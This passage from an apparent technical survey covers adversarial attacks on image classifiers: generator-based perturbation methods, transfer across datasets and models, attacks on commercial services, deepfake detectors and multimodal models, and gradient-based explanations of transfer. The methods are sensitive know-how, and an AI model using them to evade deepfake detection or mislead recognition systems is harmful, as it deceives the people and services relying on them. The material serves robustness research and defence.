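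Rescaling and clipping are the two common ways to enforce the budget. Suppose the limit is 10 grey levels and the generator's output has entries of 40 and 8. Rescaling divides every entry by four, which gives 10 and 2. Clipping limits each entry separately, which gives 10 and 8, so clipping usually uses more of the budget.

### Three early designs

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, tried generators that output a perturbation and generators that redraw the whole image. They had no fixed budget. Instead, the loss penalised the distance between the two images:

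minimise β · distance(x′, x) + distance(f(x′), r(f(x), t))

Here f gives the surrogate's probabilities, t is a chosen wrong label, and r changes the original probabilities so that t comes first and the other classes keep their order. The earlier example had probabilities of 0.66 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.10 for fox. If t is fox, r raises fox to 1.5 times the largest probability, or 0.99, and then rescales all three values to sum to 1, giving 0.35 for cat, 0.13 for dog and 0.52 for fox. Keeping the other classes in order should mean the image has to change less.

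The experiments were all targeted, so untargeted success would have been at least as high as the rates given here. On ImageNet, the generators that redrew the image made the classifier output the chosen label for 57% to 92% of photographs, depending on the design and the label. The attacks transferred poorly. One MNIST generator succeeded on 82.5% of digits against the classifier it was trained against, but on only 7.7% to 28.9% against four others, including one that differed only in its random starting weights. Training against three classifiers at once raised success on the two not used in training to 34.7% and 64.1%.

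Baluja and Fischer also noticed that their perturbation-only generators added almost the same pattern to every photograph, such as part of a soccer ball in one corner. These patterns were in effect universal perturbations.

*Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) trains a generator, GAP, to produce a universal perturbation from a fixed noise pattern or an image-specific one from the image itself. The generator rescales its output to fit the perturbation budget, and its training for untargeted attacks minimises −log(cross-entropy). *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) describes a similar design that penalises the perturbation's size in the loss instead of relying on rescaling.

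With a budget of 10/255, GAP's universal perturbations fooled VGG-16 on 83.7% of images and VGG-19 on 80.1%, a few points more than the loop over images did. The image-specific version reached 84.1% on VGG-19 and 98.3% on Inception-v3, where the universal perturbations reached 82.7%. On VGG-16 it reached only 80.8%, less than the universal perturbations. A generator that receives the image could still produce the same perturbation for every image, so the lower figure probably reflects imperfect training.

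Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, added a discriminator, a third network that learns to tell altered images from real ones while the generator learns to make that difficult. Their system, AdvGAN, outputs a perturbation and has a loss with three parts:

L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c)

The first part measures how far the surrogate's prediction is from the label the attacker wants. The second falls as the discriminator gets worse at detecting the altered images. The third penalises a perturbation only when its L2 norm exceeds c.

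The two groups disagree about whether a discriminator helps. On MNIST, Xiao and colleagues measured a success rate of 98.3% with all three parts and 91.1% without the discriminator. Poursaeed and colleagues tried adding one on ImageNet and got worse results. Requiring realism can't raise the highest loss a perturbation could reach on the surrogate, so any benefit must come from smoother training or better use of the budget. GAP's rescaling may already have provided that benefit.

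AdvGAN's images look natural. People shown an original photograph and its altered version picked the altered one as more realistic 49.4% of the time. But each pixel could change by at most 0.01 on a 0–1 scale, or about 2.5 grey levels, and most perturbations that small are hard to see.

To attack a hidden model, Xiao and colleagues first trained a local copy on the model's answers to queries, then trained the generator against the copy. This succeeded on 10.3% of images for a CIFAR-10 ResNet. Success rose to 78.5% when they alternated between training the two, updating the copy on the generator's latest images. The first copy was presumably accurate on ordinary images but not on altered ones. The method requires many queries, so it isn't a pure transfer attack.

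### Losses designed for transfer

Naseer and four colleagues changed the loss to improve transfer without queries. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), they compare the surrogate's logits on the altered image, z′, with its logits on the original, z:

rᵢ = exp(z′ᵢ − zᵢ) / (exp(z′₁ − z₁) + … + exp(z′ₘ − zₘ))

relativistic loss = −log r_y

This is ordinary cross-entropy applied to the changes in the logits. It is high when the true class has lost ground relative to the others, whatever the scores were to begin with. (The paper refers to the frozen surrogate as the discriminator, which is confusing, because it has nothing to do with telling real images from altered ones.)

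The relativistic loss mainly affects images that the surrogate labels confidently. Suppose there are 1,000 classes and the surrogate gives the true one a probability of 0.999. At the start of training, x′ is almost the same as x, and the derivative of the ordinary loss with respect to the true logit is 0.999 − 1 = −0.001. Under the relativistic loss, all the differences are near zero, every rᵢ is about 1/1,000, and the derivative is −0.999. A generator averages gradients over many images, so with ordinary cross-entropy the confidently labelled ones have hardly any influence. The size of the derivative would matter little for a sign-based attack on one image.

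When Naseer and colleagues tested the change with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the fooling rate on four other networks rose by seven to nine percentage points, for example from 79.2% to 87.0% on VGG-16. They had trained the generator on paintings instead of photographs, a kind of transfer the next section covers.

Nakka and Salzmann (2021), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, dropped the final scores altogether. Their generator, LTP, maximises the squared distance between the features of the two images at a middle layer of the surrogate:

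feature-separation loss = ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₂²

where F(x) is the output of that layer. The loss needs no labels. Nakka and Salzmann chose the middle because disturbing early layers takes large perturbations, while late layers differ too much between networks. They tried about five layers per surrogate, and the best one hardly depended on the victim.

They trained GAP, Naseer and colleagues' method and LTP on ImageNet with five different surrogates, and tested each generator on the other four networks. With a budget of 10/255, the average fooling rates were 73.5% for GAP, 76.5% for Naseer and colleagues' method and 86.8% for LTP. The relativistic loss gained only three points over GAP, and the feature loss gained another ten. Any perturbation would cause some of this fooling. In Naseer and colleagues' tests, random noise at the same budget changed 17% to 24% of labels on three networks.

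Pushing features in any direction had done poorly as a per-image attack, as the last section mentioned, so the choice of layer can't fully explain LTP's success. Nakka and Salzmann used the same loss in a ten-step PGD attack and averaged 41.8%, less than half of the generator's 86.8%, although both fooled their own surrogates almost every time. The gap is exaggerated because the PGD attack had few steps and none of the usual aids to transfer, but training on many images evidently improves transfer in a way that searching on one image doesn't. LTP's perturbations consist of repeating textures that match the surrogate's most disturbed filters, and other convolutional networks have filters for similar textures.

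### Diffusion models and the price of looking natural

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Many of these models work on a latent, a compressed version of the image that a decoder turns back into pixels. Wang and colleagues describe DiffAttack as changing the latent instead of the pixels. It searches for a latent whose decoded image fools both the surrogate and the diffusion model. It also keeps the diffusion model's self-attention maps, which record how parts of the image relate to one another, close to those of the original. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) also works in the latent space of a generative model.

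DiffAttack uses an existing generator but runs a new search for every image, so it relies on the up-front computation of training a generator without gaining the speed that a generator usually provides.

The results look more natural than ordinary perturbations but transfer less well to undefended networks. DiffAttack fools VGG-16 on 51.3% of images, compared with 99.8% for LTP. LTP can use any pattern within the budget, including textures that don't occur in photographs, while DiffAttack is limited to images that its decoder can produce and that keep the layout of the original. This limit rules out many of the patterns that disturb convolutional networks most.

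The trade-off is different against the adversarially trained network, randomised smoothing and DiffPure, where DiffAttack does five to ten points better than LTP. Perhaps changes that look like part of the scene survive the noise and cleaning in these defences better than fine repeated textures do.

### Newer generators

The newest generators in the 2026 benchmark don't outperform LTP. GE-AdvGAN updates its generator with the signs of gradients from several copies of the altered image, each with its frequencies changed. FAP concentrates the perturbation on the frequencies that seem to matter to most models. DSVA trains its generator to disturb the features of two vision transformers trained without labels, one capturing overall structure and the other local texture.

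The table shows average success rates on the benchmark's networks. For comparison, it includes BFA and DRA, two attacks from the last section that compute gradients for each image.

| Attack | VGG-16, MobileNet-v2, Inception-v3 | Four transformers | Five defended models | Benchmark average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LTP | 99.0% | 78.9% | 52.7% | 75.1% |
| Naseer and colleagues | 97.8% | 60.8% | 54.3% | 69.6% |
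| DSVA | 90.0% | 53.0% | 42.1% | 58.5% |
| GE-AdvGAN | 86.7% | 23.8% | 51.2% | 52.2% |
| DiffAttack | 49.9% | 41.7% | 43.6% | 48.2% |
| FAP | 59.4% | 26.9% | 36.8% | 42.9% |
| BFA, per image | 90.4% | 73.5% | 52.3% | 71.6% |
| DRA, per image | 96.5% | 82.0% | 82.3% | 86.4% |

The generators may not all have been trained against the same surrogate. DSVA and GE-AdvGAN fool ResNet-50 on only 68% of images, less often than they fool VGG-16, so they were probably trained against a different model. This makes the ranking of generators less reliable than the benchmark's rankings of per-image attacks.

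### When training pays off

A trained generator is very fast. GAP took 0.28 milliseconds per image on a graphics card of its time. AdvGAN altered 1,000 images in under 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for an optimisation attack. A generator can be faster than FGSM because it needs only one forward pass through what may be a small network, whereas FGSM needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole classifier. Applying a universal perturbation is faster still, since it only has to be added to the image.

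Training a generator takes a lot of computation, though. Nakka and Salzmann trained LTP on ImageNet for 80,000 steps with 16 images each, which takes 1.28 million gradients through the surrogate. MEF, which averages 77.5% in the benchmark, computes 200 gradients per image and reaches that total only after 6,400 images. A ten-step momentum attack reaches it after 128,000 images, and OPS, at its largest setting, after about 140. These comparisons leave out the computation needed to run the generator during training, so the real numbers of images are higher.

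For a typical test on 1,000 images, MEF therefore gives about the same average success as LTP while using less than a sixth of the gradients. A generator makes sense when it will alter a large dataset or a live video stream, or be reused in many later tests. Collecting training data is less of an obstacle, because the three generators that Nakka and Salzmann compared improved little when trained on more than about 5,000 images.

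### Where generators fail

LTP fools undefended convolutional networks on nearly every image, but it fools ViT on only 53.5% of images and PiT on 69.7%. MEF reaches 68.4% on ViT. Convolutional texture filters have no exact counterpart in a transformer, which would explain LTP's drop. LTP does better on Visformer (98.4%) and Swin (94.1%), which borrow more from convolutional designs. DSVA, which trains on transformer features, does slightly better than LTP on ViT, at 56.3%, but much worse on the other three transformers.

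Adversarial training stops generator attacks almost completely. The benchmark's adversarially trained network mislabels 41.1% of LTP's images, but it would mislabel about 40% without any attack. Nakka and Salzmann found the same with a ResNet-50 trained on PGD examples, which had an error rate of 53.7% on unaltered images. LTP raised that rate by 3.3 points with a budget of 16/255, and GAP and the relativistic loss raised it by less than six points.

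Other defences do much worse. HGD, which is meant to clean the image before classification, mislabels 97.3% of LTP's images but only 5.9% of I-FGSM's. It was trained to remove particular kinds of noise, and a generator's textures probably look different from those. A defender who tested HGD only with gradient attacks would badly overestimate its robustness.

The failure against adversarial training may come from the surrogate as much as from the generator. DRA's fine-tuned surrogate works much better against the benchmark's adversarially trained network, and a generator could in principle be trained on it too. The benchmark doesn't include this combination, so the cause of the failure remains unclear.

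## Transfer to other training data, other classifiers and commercial services

In most of the tests so far, the surrogate and the victim were trained on the same images with the same labels. An attacker may not know a real system's training images, its labels, or whether it is a neural network. Researchers have tested transfer when each of these differs. The mildest difference is between networks trained on different halves of one dataset.

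### Different halves of one dataset

Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves, A and B. On half A they trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, and a larger one, with layers of 123 and 456 units. On half B they trained another copy of the small network. They then found the smallest perturbations that fooled each network on test digits, and also made versions scaled up to an RMS size of 0.1, or about 25 grey levels. The table gives each network's error rate. On unperturbed digits, all three mislabel about 2%.

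| Perturbations made on | RMS size | Small, half A | Larger, half A | Small, half B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small, half A | 0.06 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Larger, half A | 0.06 | 6.3% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Small, half B | 0.06 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Small, half A | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Larger, half A | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Small, half B | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
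| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest perturbations barely transferred from one half to the other. They only just cross the surrogate's decision boundary, which makes them fragile. Those made on the small half-A network caused 5.9% errors on the half-B network, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. The error rates for the smallest perturbations all match fractions of 256, so 5.9% probably means 15 of 256 digits, which is weak evidence. The evidence for the lengthened perturbations is much stronger, with 43% errors compared with 2.7% for noise.

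Transfer also depended on the direction. At the smaller perturbation size, perturbations made on the small half-A network fooled the larger half-A network on 26.2% of digits, but those made on the larger network fooled the small one on only 6.3%. Increasing the perturbation size raised these rates to 98% and 96%, but transfer between the halves remained uneven. The larger half-A network mislabelled 50% of the digits perturbed using the half-B network, which mislabelled only 22% of those perturbed using the larger half-A network. A single transfer rate for a pair of networks therefore means little without the direction and the size of the perturbation.

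### Different pictures and different labels

*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* tests transfer between datasets that differ much more than the two halves of MNIST, which contain the same kind of digit. Naseer and colleagues trained one generator on X-rays, one on paintings and one on comics. The surrogate was ChexNet, a DenseNet-121 that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, and the victims were ImageNet networks. The table gives the victims' accuracy on altered ImageNet photographs. On unaltered ones, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 score about 74% to 75%.

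| Perturbation | Budget | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise | 10/255 | 64.7% | 70.7% | 70.3% |
| Generator trained on X-rays | 10/255 | 50.1% | 67.7% | 67.6% |
| Generator trained on comics | 10/255 | 45.8% | 59.3% | 60.4% |
| Random noise | 16/255 | 57.9% | 66.1% | 66.7% |
| Generator trained on X-rays | 16/255 | 34.0% | 58.6% | 59.8% |
| Generator trained on comics | 16/255 | 29.3% | 43.9% | 45.2% |

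Training the generator on paintings worked slightly less well than training it on comics. When trained on X-rays and limited to a budget of 10/255, the generator lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 by only about three percentage points more than noise did. VGG-19 was much easier to fool. The attack does transfer, but less well than the fooling rates suggest, because noise also changes many labels. At 32/255, for example, the X-ray generator changed 88% of VGG-19's labels, but noise alone changed 61%.

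The paper's abstract gives a much higher success rate, about 99%, for generators trained on paintings, cartoons or medical images. Those rates come from a different experiment, in which only the generator's training pictures came from outside ImageNet and the surrogate was an ordinary ImageNet network. The choice of training pictures mattered fairly little. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, generators trained on paintings, comics and ImageNet photographs fooled VGG-16 on 87.0%, 88.9% and 95.4% of images, respectively.

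Changing the surrogate matters far more. Generators trained on paintings fooled DenseNet-121 on 75.2% of images when the surrogate was the ImageNet ResNet-152, but on only 29.0% when it was ChexNet, compared with 17.1% for noise. ChexNet has the same architecture as the victim, but this evidently didn't compensate for its training on a different task. ChexNet had also had some exposure to photographs, since its training started from ImageNet weights.

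Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, went in the opposite direction, from ImageNet to seven other datasets. They trained a generator to disturb an ImageNet network's middle-layer features, as LTP does (see the previous section). A second version randomly rescales the brightness and contrast of the training images to imitate other datasets. The table gives accuracy after attacks made using VGG-16, with a budget of 10/255. The figures for birds, cars and aircraft are averages over three victim models.

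| Dataset | No attack | PGD, 100 steps | Naseer and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues, basic | With random rescaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 79.6% | 66.4% | 57.4% | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 74.3% | 48.0% | 32.4% | 22.5% | 20.8% |
| STL-10 (animals and vehicles) | 77.6% | 74.3% | 72.9% | 69.5% | 67.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.0% | 94.7% | 92.2% | 90.4% | 88.0% |
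| Birds, 200 species | 86.9% | 80.3% | 67.7% | 47.9% | 42.5% |
| Cars, 196 models | 93.6% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 59.9% | 48.9% |
| Aircraft, 100 types | 92.1% | 83.7% | 64.4% | 45.4% | 38.2% |

The attacks did serious damage on five of the datasets but little on STL-10 and SVHN. Zhang and colleagues point out that pixel values vary about twice as much in ImageNet as in SVHN. Rescaling helped on SVHN, and with DenseNet-169 as the surrogate it lowered accuracy to 81.5%, the lowest SVHN result in their tests. But unfamiliar pictures can't fully explain the weak results, because the labelled pictures in STL-10 come from ImageNet.

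### Newer generators on the same tests

*Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Jeong and Yoon, 2024) repeated the bird, car and aircraft tests with a generator whose training also uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. The training loss pushes CLIP's features for the altered image away from the text for the true class and towards the text for an unrelated class. The attack cut the nine victims' average accuracy from 90.8% to 43.9%, compared with 49.9% for LTP and 51.1% for Zhang and colleagues' basic version.

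Yang and colleagues' main comparison doesn't establish that CLIP improved on the earlier work, because it includes only the basic version of Zhang and colleagues' method. Another version, which concentrates on the parts of the image where the surrogate's features respond most strongly, had already reached 40.7% in 2022 in Zhang and colleagues' own tests with the same surrogate, victims and budget. Yang and colleagues' generator also took about 33 hours to train, compared with 12 for the basic version.

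These results depend heavily on the perturbation budget. When the same generators were limited to 6/255, the victim models kept an average accuracy of 72.1% under Yang and colleagues' attack and 78.8% under Zhang and colleagues' basic attack.

Yang and colleagues also tested their generator on ImageNet itself, where the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 74.6% to 20.9%, a relative loss of 72%. The ResNet-50 classifiers for birds, cars and aircraft lost 74%, 76% and 83% of their accuracy, so the attack was no less effective on new images and labels. It was much less effective against a transformer, ViT-B/16, whose accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 79.6% to 65.5%.

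One likely reason is that developers usually build classifiers for birds or cars by fine-tuning an ImageNet network. The surrogate and the victim then share much of what they learned, even though their final tasks have no labels in common. Training on a private dataset may therefore not protect a classifier that was fine-tuned from a public network.

### Classifiers that are not deep networks

Szegedy and colleagues also tested simpler classifiers on MNIST. Perturbations from a network with two hidden layers raised one linear classifier's error rate from 6.7% to 28.9%. Another linear classifier, with heavily restricted weights, mislabelled 21% of digits with or without them. Perturbations made on that restricted classifier made two deep networks mislabel 47% and 48% of digits. These perturbations were large, but random noise about twice the size caused error rates of only 4% to 5%.

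Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, extended the comparison to deep networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers and combinations of these. A support vector machine mislabelled 91.4% of the adversarial examples made on a logistic regression model, and a decision tree mislabelled 87.4%. The decision tree result is more surprising because a tree sorts an image through a series of yes-or-no tests on its input values, so it has no useful gradient and an attacker can't run FGSM on it directly. The attacker can instead make the examples on a model that does have a gradient.

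These early experiments used small, simple images, so the rates are poor evidence about photographs. The classifiers also worked directly on the pixels. Many older systems first convert the image into hand-designed features, and this step might remove a perturbation.

Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, tested whether adversarial examples transfer to classifiers that use histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). HOG divides a grey image into small cells and records how strongly the brightness changes in each of several directions, and the classifier receives only these summaries of the edges. Hsain and colleagues made FGSM and PGD perturbations on a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and tried them on four conventional classifiers and a shallow neural network.

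With a budget of 4/255, FGSM reduced the conventional classifiers' accuracy by between 16.6% and 59.1% of its original value, depending on the classifier and the HOG settings. AlexNet, a deep network, lost 14.4% of its accuracy. Hsain and colleagues conclude that hand-designed features offer no inherent protection.

The true effect is probably smaller than these percentages suggest, because the classifiers' scores without an attack appear to come from their own training images, which a classifier can partly memorise. Hsain and colleagues also measured accuracy by cross-validation, which tests each classifier on unaltered images left out of its training. The table compares the figures for their basic HOG setting.

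| Classifier | Unaltered, new images | Unaltered, training images | FGSM | PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest neighbours | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| Linear support vector machine | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% | 32.5% |
| Kernel support vector machine | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% | 43.2% |

The nearest-neighbour classifier did better on attacked training images than on unaltered new images, so its apparent loss of 44% may be mostly a loss of memorised answers. The linear support vector machine gives the best evidence of real transfer, because it had memorised almost nothing and still lost about a third of its accuracy to FGSM.

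With perturbations limited to 8/255 per pixel, Hsain and colleagues also report an average cosine similarity of 0.83 between the original and altered images, where 1 means that the two lists of pixel values point in the same direction. For an ordinary photograph, changes within that limit leave the similarity above 0.99, so either the perturbations exceeded the limit or the figure measures something else.

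Two of their other findings are less sensitive to memorisation. FGSM did more damage than PGD in all 32 combinations of conventional classifier and setting, as one would expect if PGD's extra steps overfit the surrogate. Normalising the contrast over larger blocks of cells raised the kernel classifier's accuracy under FGSM from 31.0% to 59.8%.

### Commercial services

An attacker usually knows least about a commercial service. In earlier attacks on services hosted by Amazon and Google, researchers chose the training data and used queries to train a copy of the resulting model. Liu and colleagues attacked Clarifai, an image-labelling company, in 2016 without doing either. They didn't know its model or its training data, and its labels differed from ImageNet's.

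Liu and colleagues submitted 100 photographs, which Clarifai labelled correctly, and then 400 altered versions. Half of the altered images came from untargeted attacks and half from targeted ones, made on either VGG-16 alone or four networks together. Most of the untargeted images fooled the service, but the paper gives exact figures only for the targeted ones. Clarifai returned labels unrelated to the true object for 57% of the targeted images made on VGG-16 and 76% of those made on four networks. It returned labels close to the chosen target for 2% and 18%, respectively. For example, when the target for a photograph of rose hips was a stupa, Clarifai's labels included "Buddha" and "temple".

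As in the earlier ImageNet tests, the perturbations were too large to show whether faint ones transfer. The targeted images made with VGG-16 had RMS changes of about 24 grey levels and those made with the four networks had about 31, which may explain part of the advantage of using four. Because the service's labels didn't match ImageNet's, Liu and colleagues had to judge for themselves whether each answer was wrong.

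Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, dealt with that problem more systematically. A service may return several labels for one picture, and its labels may not match the dataset's, so they adapted the usual success measures to both situations. They then tested 180 combinations of attack settings against four leading commercial platforms, on object recognition and on classifying people's gender from photographs. The attacks transferred poorly on average, but some settings were reliable, including plain FGSM for objects. Some conclusions from laboratory tests held on the platforms and others didn't, so a ranking of attacks on public networks may not predict their ranking on a service.

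More recent tests cover multimodal models, which answer questions about images. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, ran targeted attacks on several public CLIP models, with a budget of 8/255, to make photographs of ten public figures be mistaken for one another. Given the altered photographs, four production models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2, named the target person in 22% to 54% of cases and failed to name the real one in 84% to 96%. The second range is closer to an untargeted success rate, although the attack wasn't designed for that goal.

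### How much one surrogate can miss

The experiments above change several things at once, which makes it hard to tell which difference between surrogate and victim matters most. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) separated these differences in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* by training 60 deepfake detectors, which are classifiers that decide whether a picture of a face is genuine or manipulated. They trained one detector for every combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five sets of manipulated images.

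They attacked each of the 60 detectors with two methods on 2,000 manipulated images, producing 240,000 adversarial images with a perturbation budget of 8/255. One method was a two-class version of AutoAttack. The other lowered the detector's average margin under small random rotations, shifts, rescaling and added noise. An attack succeeded if the victim detector had flagged the manipulated image before the attack but classified it as genuine afterwards.

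On average, both methods fooled the detector they attacked on more than 99% of images. AutoAttack fooled the other detectors on an average of 7.2% of images, and the randomised attack on 19.5%. This agrees with the earlier evidence that altering the image before computing the gradient improves transfer. The table shows how many percentage points each shared property added to the success rate, with the other properties held equal.

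| Surrogate and victim share | AutoAttack | Randomised attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

The best surrogate therefore depends on the attack. Matching the victim's design helps most with AutoAttack, but matching its pretraining and training data helps more with the randomised attack. The effect of pretraining supports the explanation suggested above for the bird and car classifiers, and it matters in practice because many systems start from the same few public networks.

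Averaging over surrogates can make a detector look much safer than it is. Mamede and colleagues also counted an attack on an image as successful if any of the image's altered versions fooled the victim. By this measure, the average success rate was 96.4% with all surrogates and 64.5% after they left out every surrogate that shared the victim's exact design or whose training data included all of the victim's manipulated images.

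The 64.5% is an upper bound on what such an attacker could achieve, because reaching it requires knowing which version of each image will work, and without feedback from the victim the attacker can only guess. The exclusions leave 30 or 40 surrogates and two attacks, so each image gets at least 60 attempts. Sixty independent attempts with a 2% chance each would fool 70% of images, so the result doesn't require any single surrogate to be good.

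The detectors were also fairly weak. Given one genuine and one manipulated image from the mixed test set, they scored the manipulated one as more suspicious only about 75% of the time on average. Many of the images they caught may have scored close to the threshold, where almost any change could alter the detector's decision. A useful comparison would be to count how many of the same images flip under 60 samples of random noise.

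Even so, the gap between 7% and 64% is too large to ignore. A low success rate from one surrogate may only mean that the surrogate was a poor match, so testers should report both the average success rate across surrogates and the share of images for which at least one surrogate produced a successful adversarial example.

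## How gradients and decision boundaries explain transfer

Adversarial perturbations computed for one network fool other networks far more often than random noise of the same size does, so the networks' weaknesses must be related. Researchers have tried to explain this by comparing the networks' input gradients and the positions of their decision boundaries.

### One linear classifier behind every network

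Goodfellow and colleagues explained transfer with the same linearity they used to explain adversarial examples. If the loss is nearly linear, every perturbation that has a positive dot product with the gradient raises the loss, and a large enough one changes the label. Adversarial examples should then fill broad regions instead of isolated pockets. When Goodfellow and colleagues added larger and larger multiples of one perturbation to a digit, the wrong labels were stable over a wide range of sizes.

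Transfer also requires the two networks' gradients to have something in common. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that trained networks all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. That classifier's weights would be nearly the same if it were trained on different samples of the data, because learning algorithms generalise. If this is right, different networks should fail on the same images and give them the same wrong labels.

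To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues made FGSM examples on a maxout network trained on MNIST and gave them to softmax regression, which is linear, and to a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is far from linear because each of its units responds only to inputs near one learned point. They compared the models in pairs, counting only the examples that both models misclassified. Softmax regression gave the maxout network's wrong label 84.6% of the time. The RBF network gave the maxout network's wrong label 54.3% of the time and softmax regression's 53.6% of the time. The researchers concluded that even the RBF network behaves partly like a linear model.

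These figures leave out the examples that didn't transfer. Among all the examples that fooled the maxout network, softmax regression gave the same wrong label on 54.6% and the RBF network on 16.0%. It follows that softmax regression mislabelled about 65% of them in total and the RBF network about 29%. The more linear model was easier to fool, as the hypothesis predicts.

The agreement on labels is weaker evidence than it looks. Picking at random among nine wrong digits would give 11% agreement, but some digits resemble each other, so any classifier, linear or not, will often mistake a damaged 4 for a 9. Counting how often the models agree on digits damaged by random noise would show how much of the 84.6% comes from this resemblance. Goodfellow and colleagues say that their hypothesis doesn't explain every mistake that transfers.

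"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also reports an experiment showing that the perturbations depend little on a particular training run. The experiment used an ensemble that averaged twelve maxout networks differing only in their random seeds. Examples made against the whole ensemble fooled it 91.1% of the time, and those made against just one member fooled it 87.9% of the time. These results are for MNIST with a perturbation limit of 0.25, and results on photographs were different.

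### Nearly perpendicular gradients

Liu and colleagues compared the input gradients of their five ImageNet networks and found them almost perpendicular, with an average cosine between 0.01 and 0.04 for every pair. Even two ResNets had gradients about 88 degrees apart. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that all the networks are close to one linear classifier, since their gradients would then be close to that classifier's weights, and so to each other.

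The networks also agreed less on wrong labels. On images made with one gradient step on VGG-16, when both networks in a pair misclassified an image, they gave the same wrong label between 13% and 43% of the time. This is still far above chance, since each image has 999 possible wrong labels. But ImageNet has many nearly identical classes, such as similar dog breeds, so some agreement would occur without any shared direction.

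The perturbations still transferred. A single step along one network's gradient, which changed pixel values by about 23 grey levels (RMS), made the other networks mislabel 75% to 93% of the images. Random noise of the same size caused errors on only 14% to 33%.

A cosine of 0.02 is small, but it isn't zero. Two random directions in a space with 150,528 pixel values typically have a cosine of about 1/√150,528, or 0.003, and it is as often negative as positive. An average of 0.02 therefore reflects a real similarity. The perturbations were also very large compared with the distance to the boundary. An RMS change of 23.5 levels on a 224 by 224 colour image is an L2 norm of about 36 on the 0–1 scale. The part of it that points along the victim's gradient has length:

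36 × 0.02 ≈ 0.7

Carlini and Wagner fooled Inception-v3 with perturbations whose average size was only 0.32. So a large perturbation can push an image over the victim's decision boundary even if only 2% of it helps.

The same calculation explains why tiny perturbations fail to transfer. When Liu and colleagues kept the RMS change between 1.2 and 1.6 levels, the perturbation's L2 norm was about 2 and its useful part was about 0.04. The other networks still labelled 84% to 100% of those images correctly. The calculation is rough because it uses the distance from a different network and treats the loss as linear over a long step.

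Liu and colleagues also compared the decision boundaries directly. They took a plane through a photograph of an anemone fish, spanned by VGG-16's gradient and a random perpendicular direction, and marked the region that each of five networks labelled correctly. The edges of these regions lay close together, and along VGG-16's gradient, the first wrong label from all three ResNets was "orange". VGG-16 also had a small hole inside its correct region where it alone gave a wrong label, so a perturbation that lands there fools VGG-16 but does not transfer to the other four networks.

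The boundaries must curve, because flat boundaries and such small cosines can't produce a picture like this. If every boundary were flat and about equally far from the image, a victim whose gradient had a cosine of 0.02 with VGG-16's would have its boundary about 50 times further away along VGG-16's gradient than VGG-16's own boundary. A gradient gives only the slope at the image, while the position of the boundary depends on how the margin changes all the way there. Suppose that, at distance t along some line, one network's logit margin for the true label is 1 − t and another's is 1 − t³. At the image, the first margin is falling and the second is flat, so the second network's gradient is perpendicular to the line, but both margins reach zero at t = 1.

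Networks can therefore differ in fine detail near an image but agree on the larger shape of the region around it. This also fits the success of attacks that average gradients over a neighbourhood, which removes much of the fine detail. But this study's evidence for aligned boundaries comes from one plane through a single photograph.

In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information*, Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2023) tested whether different networks' gradients are more alike near the decision boundary. The average cosine similarity between Inception-v3's and Inception-v4's gradients was 0.016 at the original image and 0.018 at a point on each network's own boundary. Averaging Inception-v3's gradient over 20 boundary points raised it to 0.023. The first increase is very small, and the second may come more from averaging than from the boundary, since they didn't average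 over 20 points elsewhere for comparison.

A slightly better direction can greatly shorten the distance to another model's decision boundary. An ordinary sign step computed on Inception-v3 had to be 39.6 grey levels long, on average, to reach Inception-v4's boundary. The distance was 21.2 levels with the averaged boundary gradients and 25.5 with Admix, which averages over images mixed with other photographs.

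### Counting adversarial directions

If only one direction led out of each network's correct region, a perturbation would transfer between two networks only if their directions were nearly the same. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues estimated how many such directions there are by looking for perturbations at right angles to one another that all fool the same network.

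Suppose the loss must rise by γ for the label to change, and the L2 budget is ε. If g is the gradient, a step of length ε raises the loss by about ε‖g‖ times the cosine of its angle to g. So the step works if this cosine is at least

α = γ / (ε‖g‖)

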